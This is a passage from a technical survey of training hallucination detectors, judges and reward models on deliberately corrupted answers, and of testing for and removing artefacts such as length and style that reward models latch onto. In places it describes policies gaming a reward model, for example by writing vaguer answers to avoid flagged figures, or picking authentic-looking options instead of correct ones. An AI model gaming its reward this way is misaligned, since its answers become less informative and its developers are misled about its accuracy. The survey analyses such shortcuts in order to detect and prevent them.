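The measure seems sound. It averaged 0.97 on summaries that people had found to be free of errors and 0.81 on those with errors.

The benefit of the corrupted summaries is small, and it disappears at 3 billion parameters. Even the smallest model's 4-point lead is uncertain, because it is no larger than the score's standard deviation and because another table in the paper lists the imitation model's score as 0.75 instead of 0.73. The larger models may have had little room to improve. They may also rarely make the kind of mistake that the corruptor introduced, in which case learning to avoid it wouldn't help them.

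One result conflicts with the idea that cleaner corruption works better. When the corruptor swapped only names, dates and numbers, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.71, slightly below imitation. It beat imitation only when the corruptor also paraphrased some of the text. The differences are small enough to be chance. Alternatively, the paraphrases may have added the kind of unsupported details that small models produce, which swapping names doesn't do.

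Lakara and colleagues also tried giving the model three corrupted summaries for each reference, combined in several ways. No combination did better than a single corrupted summary, and they conclude that "less is more". But the additional summaries were more heavily paraphrased, so the number of wrong examples and their quality changed together. Three lightly changed summaries might have worked better.

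#### Detecting errors from inside the model

Finally, they trained a simple classifier to detect faulty summaries from a model's internal activations. They measured it with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged summaries that contain errors) and recall (the share of faulty summaries that are flagged). On summaries by GPT-4, Llama 2 and other models, F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.44 when the activations came from a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on corrupted summaries instead of from an untrained one. For the two larger models, the gain was 0.01 or 0.02. Flagging every summary would score about 0.36, and a Llama 2 model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.59.

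When each trained model's activations were used to detect errors in its own summaries, F1 fell from 0.81 for the smallest model to 0.68 and 0.56 for the larger ones. The paper concludes that larger models are worse at detecting their own errors. However, F1 depends on how common errors are, and the smallest model had 76 faulty summaries in 100, compared with 52 and 31 for the others. Flagging every summary as faulty would have scored 0.86, 0.68 and 0.47. Only the largest model beat that baseline, so the reported decline probably results from the choice of measure.

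### Training judges

A judge compares or grades answers, usually after writing out some reasoning, and its verdicts can serve as rewards. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, a team at Meta used corrupted text to train a judge for pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from raw text. The team cut web documents into an opening and a continuation of 128 tokens, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama corrupt the continuation. An 8-billion-parameter Llama then learned to pick the better version. Each pair appeared in both orders, so the judge couldn't succeed by always choosing the first option. The training set had 75,432 examples.

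Training rewarded the judge only for correct verdicts and did not prescribe its reasoning. Before training, the judge tended to choose whichever continuation seemed more complete, and its accuracy on held-out pairs was about 50 percent. Training raised that to over 90 percent. The 70-billion-parameter model did better than the judge when neither was trained, scoring 66 to 85 percent depending on the kind of text.

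The judge may have scored over 90 percent by learning to recognise rewritten text, since people wrote most of the original continuations and a Llama model wrote all the corrupted ones.

How well the judge trains a policy matters more, because there it has to compare texts that all come from one model. The team had a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama write eight continuations of each opening, and used the ones the judge ranked highest and lowest as a DPO pair. After this training, the policy's continuations beat those of the original model 72.1 percent of the time. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, given only a prompt and no extra training, the figure was 84.3 percent.

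This is a respectable result, since the corruption-trained judge has about a fifteenth as many parameters as GPT-OSS-120B and the comparison was tilted against it. GPT-OSS-120B was also used to pick the winning continuations in the final test, with the same prompt as in training, so the policy trained on its judgments had an obvious advantage. The team didn't train a policy with the 8-billion-parameter judge from before its training on corrupted text, so it isn't clear how much of the 72.1 percent comes from the corruption pairs.

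The test also measured overall quality, and the judge's prompt puts coherence ahead of factual accuracy. The paper's gain on factuality benchmarks, from 42.3 to 57.6, came from a separate experiment in which GPT-OSS-120B checked each continuation against the original text. That gain is evidence for giving a judge a reference to check against, but it isn't evidence about corruption pairs.

### Ordering the errors from easy to hard

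In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to detect hallucinations using a curriculum, which orders training examples from easy to hard. The 17,000 pairs came from MedHallu, a dataset of medical questions with deliberately false answers, and HaluEval, which has similar material on general topics. A checking model called MiniCheck estimated how likely it was that the accompanying text supported each false answer. The team discarded answers that scored below 0.25 as too easy, then ran DPO on the rest, from the least convincing to the most convincing.

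The sorting has the same weakness as the fool rate, because some of the most convincing "false" answers may be true. Still, removing the answers above 0.75 lowered the average F1 of the 3-billion-parameter model from 0.756 to 0.712, so the most convincing answers seem to have helped on balance.

The curriculum beat random order in all four comparisons that the paper reports:

| Model and test | F1, random order | F1, easy to hard |
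|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, MedHallu | 0.528 | 0.664 |
| 1 billion, HaluEval | 0.446 | 0.611 |
| 3 billion, MedHallu | 0.694 | 0.759 |
| 3 billion, HaluEval | 0.631 | 0.753 |

The smaller model's gains mean very little, because training mostly made it flag more answers as hallucinated. About half of the test answers are hallucinated, so a detector that flags every answer gets an F1 of 0.667, which is higher than this model's F1 on either test. Its accuracy was 52.7 percent on MedHallu and 46.8 percent on HaluEval. Its precision and F1 on MedHallu imply that it flagged about 95 percent of the false answers and nearly as many of the true ones.

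With training, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 56.6 to 78.2 percent on MedHallu and from 73.2 to 76.7 percent on HaluEval. But the paper gives no accuracy for the random order, so it is uncertain how much the order contributed, even for this model.

Pandit and colleagues also replaced the deliberately false answers with natural errors, which they got by asking a language model the questions and keeping its wrong answers. On MedHallu, accuracy was 71.7 percent with the natural errors and 78.2 percent with the deliberate ones. But the false answers in the test were also made deliberately, by the same method as much of the training data, so a fair comparison would also need a test made of natural errors.

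Training on each dataset alone shows how much the source of the errors matters. These are the accuracies of the 3-billion model:

| Training data | MedHallu | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 73.2% |
| MedHallu | 78.4% | 59.3% |
| HaluEval | 64.4% | 79.3% |
| Both | 78.2% | 76.7% |

Training the model to spot MedHallu's false answers made it 14 points worse at spotting HaluEval's. It probably learned features peculiar to MedHallu's false answers, or to medical writing, that misled it elsewhere, rather than a general skill of checking an answer against a text. The model trained on both MedHallu and HaluEval improved by 2.5 to 6.4 points on three further datasets, but its average of 59 percent there was well below its results on the datasets it had trained on.

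### Labels for the place of an error

A preference label applies to a whole answer. If a 200-token answer has one wrong number, the label shows only that the answer is worse than another, so the model has to learn which part is wrong. When the error was added deliberately, comparing the corrupted answer with the original gives a label for every token, without people having to mark the errors by hand.

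Let $z_t$ be 1 if the corruptor changed token $t$ and 0 if it didn't, and let $q_t$ be the model's estimate of the probability that the token is wrong. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the usual loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[z_t \log q_t + (1-z_t)\log(1-q_t)\big].$$

Comparing the original and corrupted answers to locate errors works best when the corruptor swaps single words. If it rewrites the whole answer, as in Rosset and colleagues' recipe, the comparison marks every reworded phrase as an error, even those that are still true. The list of changed claims helps, but someone still has to find each claim in the rewritten text.

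Even with a clean swap, the changed word isn't always where the statement becomes false. If a corruptor replaces "Canberra" with "Sydney" in "Canberra is the capital of Australia", the label falls on "Sydney". A model that reads from left to right has seen nothing false at that point, since the sentence could still say that Sydney is the largest city in Australia. The statement becomes false only at the last word. The model can predict the label if the question asked for the capital, but otherwise it has to guess, and the easiest guess is that names are likely to be wrong.

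Token-level accuracy also makes poor models look good. If 3 tokens in 200 are wrong, a model that marks every token as correct has an accuracy of 98.5 percent. Precision and recall on the wrong tokens are much more informative.

To rank whole answers, a developer has to combine each answer's token scores into one. With averaging, a single error among hundreds of correct tokens barely lowers the score. Multiplying the probabilities that each token is correct penalizes long answers, because 200 tokens at 0.99 each give 0.13. Using only the worst token's score avoids both problems, but one false alarm can give a good answer a low score.

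#### TLDR

In 2024, Deqing Fu and colleagues at Meta and the University of Southern California applied token labels to image descriptions. Their model, TLDR ("token-level detective reward"), reads an image and its description and scores each token of the description. To make the training data, the team changed details in correct descriptions, such as the colour, position or number of objects, and labelled the changed tokens as wrong.

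Images suit this method because the input always contains the evidence. A reward model can't determine from the words alone whether a bus is red or blue, as long as the corruptor doesn't favour unusual colours. Fu and colleagues were concerned that ordinary reward models for images rely too much on the text, and small changes that can only be checked against the picture address this directly.

Existing image models could correct their own descriptions when given the token scores, and human annotators who saw the scores corrected descriptions about three times as fast. Helping annotators is a modest but robust use of planted errors, because a person can ignore a false alarm, while a policy in reinforcement learning would learn from it.

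#### FG-PRM

Mathematical solutions divide naturally into steps. A process reward model scores each step, whereas an ordinary reward model scores only the whole answer. Labels for each step are hard to get. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI paid people to label about 800,000 steps. A cheaper method has a language model finish the solution many times from each step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. With ten steps and eight attempts per step, this takes 80 attempts for one solution. The method can also label a wrong step as correct if the model recovers from the error later.

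For their fine-grained process reward model, FG-PRM (2024), Ruosen Li, Ziming Luo and Xinya Du instead used language models to insert six types of error into correct solutions. The errors range from invented facts and contradictions of the problem statement to failures of logic. Because the altered step and the error type are both known, each rewrite provides a label for the error's location and another for its type.

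The steps after the error are harder to handle. Suppose a shop sells three boxes of four pens and five single pens, at £2 a pen. The correct steps are 3 × 4 = 12, 12 + 5 = 17 and 17 × 2 = 34. If the corruptor changes only the first result, to 14, the next step still uses 12, and a model can find the error from the mismatch. If the corruptor also recalculates the later steps, it gets 14 + 5 = 19 and 19 × 2 = 38. Both steps are correct arithmetic on a wrong number. Labelling them as wrong teaches the model to penalise valid reasoning, while labelling them as right gives a high score to steps that lead to a wrong answer. Either choice can work if the developer uses the scores in a way that suits the labels.

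Li, Luo and Du reported that FG-PRM classified errors better than ChatGPT and Claude 3, and that using it to choose among several solutions improved results on GSM8K and MATH, two standard collections of mathematics problems. The second finding matters more because those solutions were language models' ordinary attempts at the problems, without deliberately added errors.

#### Later error locators

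More recent work has extended the idea to other kinds of text. In *FormalRx*, each planted error has a type as well as a label of right or wrong. Critics trained on inserted bugs point out faults in code. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a detector that marks hallucinations token by token. The paper suggests that the detector's scores could be used as a separate reward for each token, though the detector isn't itself a reward model.

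Token-level rewards could make reinforcement learning more precise. If one token in a 200-token answer is a wrong number, a single score for the whole answer lowers the reward of all 200 tokens, while token-level scores lower only the reward of the wrong one. DPO on corruption pairs already gets part of this benefit, because the identical text before the first change cancels out of the loss. In Mask-DPO (2024), Yuzhe Gu and colleagues go further, using sentence-level labels to avoid penalising true sentences in the rejected answer.

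A more precise locator also shows the policy more exactly what to avoid. If a corruptor changes only names and numbers, a locator trained on its output will raise false alarms mainly on names and numbers. A policy could then get more reward by writing "many people" instead of a figure, which would reduce its errors by making its answers less informative.

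## How to test for artefacts and remove them

A reward model could rank 80 percent of held-out corruption pairs correctly by relying on one stock phrase, so high accuracy on these pairs doesn't show that it detects falsehood. A quick way to check for artefacts is to train a second classifier that can't judge truth, such as one that receives only the length of each answer. If this classifier can still distinguish originals from corruptions, the pairs probably contain an artefact that a reward model could use too.

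### Classifiers that cannot judge truth

Two teams made this kind of test well known in 2018 by applying it to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the second sentence, which isn't enough to settle the question. The classifier still picked the right label for about 67 percent of a widely used test set, compared with 34 percent for always picking the most common label. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences had fallen into habits, such as using "nobody" or "never" in contradictions. Three leading models scored roughly 15 points lower on the items this classifier got wrong than on the whole test set. Adam Poliak and colleagues tried the same approach on ten datasets, and on six of them it did better than always picking the most common label.

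For corruption pairs, the classifier has to be too simple to hold many facts, even when the question is withheld, because the answer often states the whole claim. A large language model can reject "water boils at 83°C at 2,000 metres" without seeing the question. A simpler classifier can use length alone, a few surface statistics, or TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to rare ones. If answers have to agree with a document, a developer can use a stronger classifier and withhold the document.

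Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen false answer as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

This measure can miss an artefact that a reward model would easily learn. Suppose every corrupted answer is exactly five words longer than its original, and the originals are spread evenly between 20 and 600 words. When all the answers are pooled, length barely separates corrupted answers from originals, with an AUROC of about 0.51. But the loss only compares two answers to the same question, so a reward model that scores longer answers lower would rank every pair correctly. A blind test for corruption pairs should therefore train its classifier on the difference in length or style within each pair. The audits below mostly classify answers one at a time, so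 they may underestimate what a reward model could exploit.

### Artefacts in hallucination datasets

*Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) measured the answers in PHANTOM, a dataset of questions about company filings. Each of its 15,443 pairs has a true and a false answer to the same question. The false answers average 76.5 words and the true ones 35.0. No false answer has fewer than 28 words, while the median true answer has 25, so more than half of the true answers can be identified by length without error. A rule that labels every answer of more than 55 words false would be right about 75 percent of the time. PHANTOM's builders generated both kinds of answer with the same Llama model, so the difference in length probably comes from the instructions they gave it.

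HaluBench, another collection of true and false answers, has a similar problem. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) found that a TF-IDF classifier given only the answers reached an AUROC of 0.84, and filtered the dataset before using it. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) had treated HaluBench as free of such artefacts because its own text-based score was at chance there. But that score measures how much a false answer's wording overlaps with the reference answer's, so it can miss a pattern that many false answers share. The best detectors in *PARALLAX*, which read a model's internal activations, reached 0.91 on HaluBench. On RAGTruth, where people had marked the errors in ordinary model outputs, none of the 22 methods did significantly better than chance. Some of the success on HaluBench may therefore come from artefacts.

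The overlap score reached 0.98 on *HaluEval* (2023), a set of 30,000 false samples that ChatGPT generated for question answering, dialogue and summarisation. A reward model doesn't have the reference answer to compare with, so this score isn't direct evidence of a shortcut.

Chundru and Biswas (2026) ran a more useful test in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to detect HaluEval's false answers using the source passage, then removed the passage at test time.

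| Task | F1 with the passage | F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Summarisation | 0.96 | 0.73 |

Chundru and Biswas conclude that the detector compares answers with the passage. This is plausible for summaries, where its score of 0.73 without the passage is not far above the 0.667 it would get by flagging everything. For question answering, the result suggests otherwise, because the detector hardly needed the passage. A model this small is unlikely to know enough trivia to reach 0.96 by spotting implausible names and numbers from the question and answer alone, as they suggest. It could more easily use differences in how HaluEval's right and false answers are written. For example, when one question asks which of two magazines started first, the right answer is just the name "Arthur's Magazine", and the false one is a full sentence,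 "First for Women was started first." The test may even understate the problem, since a detector trained without the passage would have had more reason to learn such differences.

Chundru and Biswas then used the same detector to judge a 0.5-billion-parameter model that they trained with DPO on 21,000 HaluEval pairs. The share of the model's answers that the detector flagged fell from 85.5 to 37.7 percent. They acknowledge that the detector and the model learned from the same pairs. Much of the drop could have come from the model copying the style of HaluEval's correct answers, without getting more facts right.

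Length can also predict errors that nobody planted. A longer answer usually makes more claims, so it has more chances to be wrong. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of chest X-ray descriptions, outputs with hallucinations averaged 1,297 characters, while those without averaged 402. A model given only the length reached an AUROC of 0.843, although length did not help on narrow questions with short answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a weaker link for short factual questions, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

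A blind classifier can succeed without an artefact, but its success on corruption pairs is usually due to one. The corrupted answer should make as many claims as the original, so any extra length comes from the corruptor. Even where longer answers contain more errors, a reward model that penalises length would mainly teach the policy to write less.

### Whether the reward model uses the artefact

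A blind classifier tests only the pairs. To test the reward model, a developer can split the held-out pairs by whether the blind classifier ranked them correctly. Suppose the blind classifier is right on 80 percent of pairs and the reward model on 90 percent. The reward model might score 97 percent on the pairs that the classifier ranked correctly and only 62 percent on the rest (0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.90). The 62 percent is a better guide than the 90 percent to what the reward model can do without the artefact. It may be slightly too low, because in some of the remaining pairs the artefact points to the wrong answer.

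A more direct test needs a third text. In the list-corrupt-rewrite recipe, the developer can skip the corruption step and have the same language model rewrite the answer around its original, true claims. This truthful rewrite should have the same signs of rewriting as the corrupted answer but none of its errors. If $O$ is the original, $T$ the truthful rewrite and $C$ the corrupted answer, the gap in scores splits into two parts:

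$$r(O) - r(C) = \underbrace{[r(O) - r(T)]}_{\text{rewriting}} + \underbrace{[r(T) - r(C)]}_{\text{falsehood}}.$$

If the reward model scores the original answer 2.0, the truthful rewrite 0.6 and the wrong version 0.5, the total gap of 1.5 looks good, but 1.4 of it comes from the rewriting. The test depends on the rewrite being truthful, so someone has to check at least a sample.

### The GooseReason audit

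*When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (Xin, 2026) tested both the GooseReason dataset and the models trained on it. GooseReason contains 700,000 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, code and science. For each question, its builders removed an important passage from a real document and had a language model invent wrong replacements. Because only the correct option comes from the document, a policy could learn to pick the option that looks authentic.

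#### The artefact in the data

Xin computed five statistics for each option that don't depend on its meaning: the share of rare words, how uneven the word lengths are, how uneven the sentence lengths are, how evenly the text uses different characters, and how far its mix of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech is from a reference mix. Xin then tested whether two classifiers could use these statistics to tell correct options from wrong ones. The classifiers were logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the statistics, and boosted trees, which can fit more irregular patterns.

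| Domain | Options | AUROC, boosted trees | AUROC, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 315,499 | 0.562 | 0.551 |
| Mathematics | 101,926 | 0.584 | 0.598 |
| Science | 102,414 | 0.583 | 0.569 |
| Code | 111,159 | 0.416 | 0.503 |

The artefact looks weak, but five statistics can only show that it is at least this strong. A language model reads the whole text and could find signs of machine writing that these statistics miss.

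The score of 0.416 for code is odd because it is well below chance. Xin checked ten code questions by hand and found that every wrong option was the correct code with one token changed, such as "<" turned into ">". Near-identical texts explain a score of 0.5, but not one clearly below it. A likely cause is the way the data was split. If the correct option was in the training part and its near-copies were in the test part, boosted trees could memorise the correct option's statistics and then label the near-copies as correct. Logistic regression can't memorise individual examples like this, and it scored 0.503. The paper doesn't state whether the options for one question stayed together in the split.

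One-token changes can create another shortcut, which a classifier that reads one option at a time can't find. If three wrong options are each made by changing a different token of the correct code, each differs from the correct option by one token and from the other wrong options by two. The correct option is then the most similar to the rest, so a policy could pick it without understanding the program. This shortcut is available to a judge that compares several corrupted copies with their original, but not to a reward model that scores each answer separately.

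#### The test on policies

Xin then made a control version of the data in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model paraphrased every option, right and wrong. For code, the model only renamed variables and changed formatting and comments, because a full paraphrase might have repaired the bug. Xin trained two policies from Qwen3-1.7B, one on the original data and one on the paraphrased data, using reinforcement learning that rewarded the correct letter.

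The test had three versions, each with the same 900 questions. The first used the original options, and the second used the paraphrased options. The third also used the paraphrased options, but restored one wrong option to its original wording. Xin expected a policy that relies on authentic-looking text to choose the restored option, and defined the exploitation gap as the drop in accuracy from the second version to the third.

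| Policy trained on | Original | Paraphrased | One option restored | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.283 | 0.212 | 0.191 | 0.021 |
| Paraphrased data | 0.299 | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.027 |

If training on the original data had taught the shortcut, the gap in the first row should be larger, but it is slightly smaller. Xin concludes that the policies did not exploit a detectable artefact under this training budget.

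This null result is weak evidence, mainly because the policies may have learned almost nothing. Both policies scored below 0.25, the score expected from guessing, on both altered tests. In mathematics they scored between 0.10 and 0.17 on every version, including the original. Many replies may have contained no valid letter, because the policies had only 16 tokens to answer and could not reason first. The paper gives no score for the untrained model, so it isn't clear whether training improved anything. Each policy trained for only 60 steps with a batch size of 8, which covers at most 480 of the 3,000 training questions.

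The numbers are also too noisy to reveal a modest effect. The two gaps correspond to about 19 and 24 questions out of 900, and each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Each policy had only one run, so the variation between runs is unknown. The results by subject are also mixed. According to the text, the control policy's gap matched or exceeded that of the policy trained on original data in code and science, but in the table the science gap is 0.050 for the control and 0.063 for the other policy.

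The third test may also have been built the wrong way round. The restored option uses wording that the first language model invented, so it looks just like the wrong options in the original training data. A policy that had learned to avoid machine-written options should avoid this one, which would raise its accuracy instead of lowering it. A better test would include a machine-written correct option and a human-written wrong one.

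Comparing the first two tests avoids this problem. If the policy trained on original data relied on authentic text, it should lose more accuracy than the control when paraphrasing removes that text. It lost 7.1 points, close to the control's 6.6, so this comparison doesn't suggest a learned shortcut either, though it is just as noisy.

Even a clean null result would be weak evidence about reward models, because the policy in Xin's experiment earned a reward only when it happened to choose the right letter. A reward model gets a label for every pair, and usually trains on far more than 480 pairs. Xin's distinction between an artefact that exists and one that a model uses is still useful, and the same paraphrased control would work with a reward model.

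### Rewriting both answers in the same way

The first way to remove artefacts is to rewrite the original answer as well as the corrupted one, as in Xin's control data. If the same model rewrites both with the same prompt, signs of rewriting no longer identify the false answer, and differences in format should shrink. Differences in length may remain, since a faithful paraphrase of a long answer is usually long. Rewriting also leaves artefacts in the content, such as a contradiction between two claims or a corruptor's tendency to change dates.

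The main danger is that the paraphraser undoes the error. A language model that rewrites "water boils at about 83°C at 2,000 metres" may write 93°C, because that is the more probable figure. It can also damage the original. Suppose it repairs 10 percent of the false answers and introduces an error into 5 percent of the true ones, independently. Out of 10,000 pairs:

| State of the pair after rewriting | Pairs |
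|---|---|
| Better answer true, worse answer false | 8,550 |
| Both true | 950 |
| Both false | 450 |
| Better answer false, worse answer true | 50 |

Only 50 labels are reversed, but in another 1,400 pairs the two answers no longer differ in truth. If the rewriting has also removed the differences in style, the labels on those pairs are close to random.

Random labels may increase a reward model's reliance on length. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the better and worse labels in a public preference dataset at different rates. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with clean labels and 0.39 with half of the labels swapped. The paper reports the two figures as different kinds of correlation, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Unlike swapping labels, corrupting an answer changes its text and should leave the label right. The finding is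 relevant here only because failed corruptions and repaired errors add similar noise.

Someone using the list-corrupt-rewrite recipe could avoid a separate paraphrasing step by training on the truthful rewrite and the corrupted answer. The same rewriting step then produces both texts, each from a list of claims that the writer has to keep. Checking the finished text against each claim on its list would catch many accidental repairs. For programs, tests can catch them.

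### Adding pairs that differ only in style

Instead of removing a difference in style, a developer can add examples in which it has no effect on the label. An original and its truthful rewrite make such a pair, and the correct label is a tie. The Bradley-Terry loss can treat a tie as half a win for each answer:

$$L_{tie} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

The loss on a tie is lowest, at 0.693, when both answers get the same score. It rises to 0.813 at a gap of 1 and 1.127 at a gap of 2, whichever answer scores higher. A reward model that penalises signs of rewriting now incurs extra loss on every tie.

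Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds two kinds of pairs to the original preference data. These are neutral pairs, which are such ties, and causal pairs, which differ in one quality. An optional filtering step comes before training.

Crome attaches both answers to an unrelated question, which saves work because nobody has to check whether a rewrite stayed truthful. But a reward model could learn to ignore the stock phrase only when the answer doesn't fit the question, and still rely on it when the answer does. Labelling an original answer and its truthful rewrite as a tie would prevent this, but would require more checking.

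Any set of ties covers only the differences in style that someone thought to include. Pathmanathan and Huang, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, propose a way to find others automatically. Their method, REFORM, has a language model write new answers token by token and uses the reward model's score to steer it. For a good answer, it picks likely tokens that lower the score, and for a bad answer it picks tokens that raise it. REFORM then adds the answers that the reward model ranks wrongly to its training data, with the correct label. On two datasets about harmful requests, this made reward models 35 to 45 percent more robust, on average, to padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings.

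REFORM relies on knowing the right label for each new answer without checking it. This is fairly safe for harmful requests, because a model trained to refuse will mostly write refusals. No such model exists for truth, so if a policy is steered towards answers that the reward model scores low, some will score low because they are false. Using the method on facts would require checking each new answer or limiting the search to rewordings that leave the claims unchanged.

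### Filtering out the easy pairs

A developer can also use a blind classifier to select the training data. The developer trains it on one part of the pairs and applies it to the rest, because a classifier can memorise the pairs it trained on. The developer then drops the pairs it ranks correctly with confidence, and repeats the process with the parts exchanged. The 2019 paper WinoGrande, which introduced a test of whether models can work out what a pronoun refers to, used a related method. It repeatedly trained simple classifiers on random parts of the data and removed the questions they solved most often, which reduced about 44,000 questions to about 12,000.

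Dropping every pair that the classifier solves goes too far, as the stock-phrase example shows. The phrase appeared only in the corrupted answer in 64 percent of pairs, only in the original in 4 percent, and in both or neither in 32 percent. After the 64 percent are dropped, every remaining pair that the phrase can separate has it in the *original*. A reward model can then rank 56 percent of the remaining pairs correctly by preferring the phrase and guessing when it doesn't separate the answers. To make the phrase useless, the developer has to keep a random subset of the dropped pairs equal to 4 percent of the original data, which still discards 60 percent of all pairs.

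The filter only removes artefacts that the classifier can detect. A classifier that uses only length will miss overused phrases. A stronger classifier catches more, but it may also start to detect whether answers are correct. The filter will then remove pairs because their errors are easy to recognise. It will also keep more of the mislabelled pairs, as selecting for a high fool rate does. A truly blind classifier should avoid this, since it can't distinguish a failed corruption from a successful one.

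### Penalising surface features

The remaining repairs change the training loss rather than the pairs. Their results are the most detailed, but neither of the two methods below has been tried on corruption pairs.

#### DynaCF

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, give less weight to pairs that the reward model seems to be ranking by style. Before training, simple rules make up to six variants of each better answer by removing headings and bullet points, cutting repetition or toning down confident wording. A variant must share enough words with the original answer, and in mathematics and code it must also keep all the numbers. During training, the method compares the normal gap $\Delta$ with the gap $\Delta_k$ that results when variant $k$ replaces the better answer:

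$$s = \text{average of } |\Delta - \Delta_k| + \mu \times \text{share of variants with } \Delta_k < 0, \qquad w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s).$$

The constant $\mu$ sets the extra penalty for variants that reverse the ranking, and $w$ multiplies the pair's Bradley-Terry loss. If the normal gap is 1.2 and two variants reduce it to 0.9 and 0.7, the average change is 0.4 and the pair gets 60 percent of its normal weight. The first 5 percent of training uses the ordinary loss, so that the model learns some preferences before they are measured.

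The team trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. The RM-Bench rows split the results by which answer had the richer style. RM-Bench's chat section contains planted factual errors like the one about Schrödinger's cat.

| Test | 4B, ordinary | 4B, DynaCF | 8B, ordinary | 8B, DynaCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 69.0 | 73.1 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
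| Right answer richer | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 90.4 |
| Styles match | 74.4 | 78.2 | 76.6 | 78.0 |
| Wrong answer richer | 41.3 | 50.0 | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 65.5 | 71.2 | 68.1 | 72.1 |
| RewardBench 2, overall | 63.5 | 66.1 | 67.9 | 68.0 |

The gains are largest where style favours the wrong answer, as they should be, and the method adds only about 12 percent more computation. But even after training with DynaCF, the smaller model only reaches chance accuracy when the wrong answer has the richer style. The improvement on chat suggests the method may help with factual errors, but the paper reports no factuality score from RewardBench 2, where the larger model's overall gain is negligible.

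Two variations did worse. Measuring the sensitivity once, before training, lowered the 4B model's RM-Bench score to 66.4, below its score with the ordinary loss. Until a reward model has learned to rank answers, its sensitivity doesn't help predict which shortcuts it will adopt. Adding the restyled answers as extra training pairs, each still ranked above the worse answer, lowered average accuracy over three benchmarks from 74.9 to between 73.8 and 74.4. That is still higher than the 71.9 from ordinary training. The result isn't evidence against Crome's approach, because these pairs weren't ties.

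DynaCF would need changes to work on corruption pairs. It restyles only the better answer, while most marks of corruption are in the worse one, a limitation that Liu, Miao and colleagues mention. Outside mathematics and code, DynaCF doesn't require a variant to keep its numbers, so a shortened answer could lose the figure that makes it correct. Its score would then drop for good reason, but DynaCF would treat the drop as a sign of reliance on style. And if nearly every pair has the same artefact, lowering all their weights does little more than slow training. The method needs some pairs without the artefact, which would then have more relative weight.

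#### PRISM

Ye and colleagues penalise several surface features at once. Their method, PRISM, measures each answer's length and the variety of its vocabulary, and has GPT-4o rate its flattery, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma(\Delta - \lambda_1 K) + \lambda_2 R.$$

$K$ is close to 1 when the two answers have similar features and close to 0 when their features differ. $R$ is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward model's scores and each feature within a batch of answers, so it grows when longer or more flattering answers tend to get higher or lower scores.

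Like F-DPO's penalty, the $K$ term requires a larger gap from some pairs, in this case those with matching style. But its effect is tiny, because the weight $\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1, which raises the gradient of an undecided pair from 0.50 to at most 0.525. If the method reduces reliance on style, most of the effect probably comes from $R$.

On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained with PRISM scored 87.8. The paper reports 83.6 for an ordinary reward model of the same size, but that model's four category scores average 84.7, so the gain is about 3 points. The correlations with length, tone and flattery fell to almost zero.

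PRISM's results on RM-Bench are less favourable. It chose correctly 76.3 percent of the time when styles matched and 46.9 percent when the wrong answer had the richer style. A Skywork reward model of the same size, without PRISM, scored 74.7 and 46.6 percent. So a model whose scores barely correlate with length can still do slightly worse than guessing when the wrong answer has the richer style. This may be because RM-Bench's richer answers use headings and bullet points, which aren't among PRISM's features. It may also be because $R$ compares answers to different questions. As with the five-word difference in length, there can be a strong effect within each pair even when the correlation across all answers is close to zero.

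Penalising a reward model's correlation with a feature can also penalise correct scores if the feature is itself correlated with truth. In PHANTOM, false answers are much longer, so the scores of a perfect detector (1 for every true answer, 0 for every false one) would have a correlation of about −0.48 with length. $R$ would penalise this correlation as if it came from a shortcut, and push the scores away from the truth. PRISM's list of features carries the same risk because it includes helpfulness, which ought to raise an answer's score. On corruption pairs, a correlation penalty is safe only after filtering or rewriting has made the feature independent of truth. Running the blind classifier again on the repaired pairs, preferably with features that the filter didn't use, would test for this independence.

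## Whether planted errors prepare a model for natural ones

A reward model that ignores artefacts can still learn to detect only the kinds of error that its corruptor makes, such as wrong names and numbers. Held-out corruption pairs won't reveal this, because the same corruptor made them. The test has to use natural errors, which models make while trying to answer correctly.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, sort tests for hallucination detectors by the source of the errors they contain. Natural errors occur in ordinary model outputs, semi-natural errors occur when someone sets up conditions that provoke them, and synthetic errors are constructed deliberately. They argue that a score depends on both the detector and the test, so a detector that does well on synthetic errors may not do well on natural ones.

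### How the errors differ

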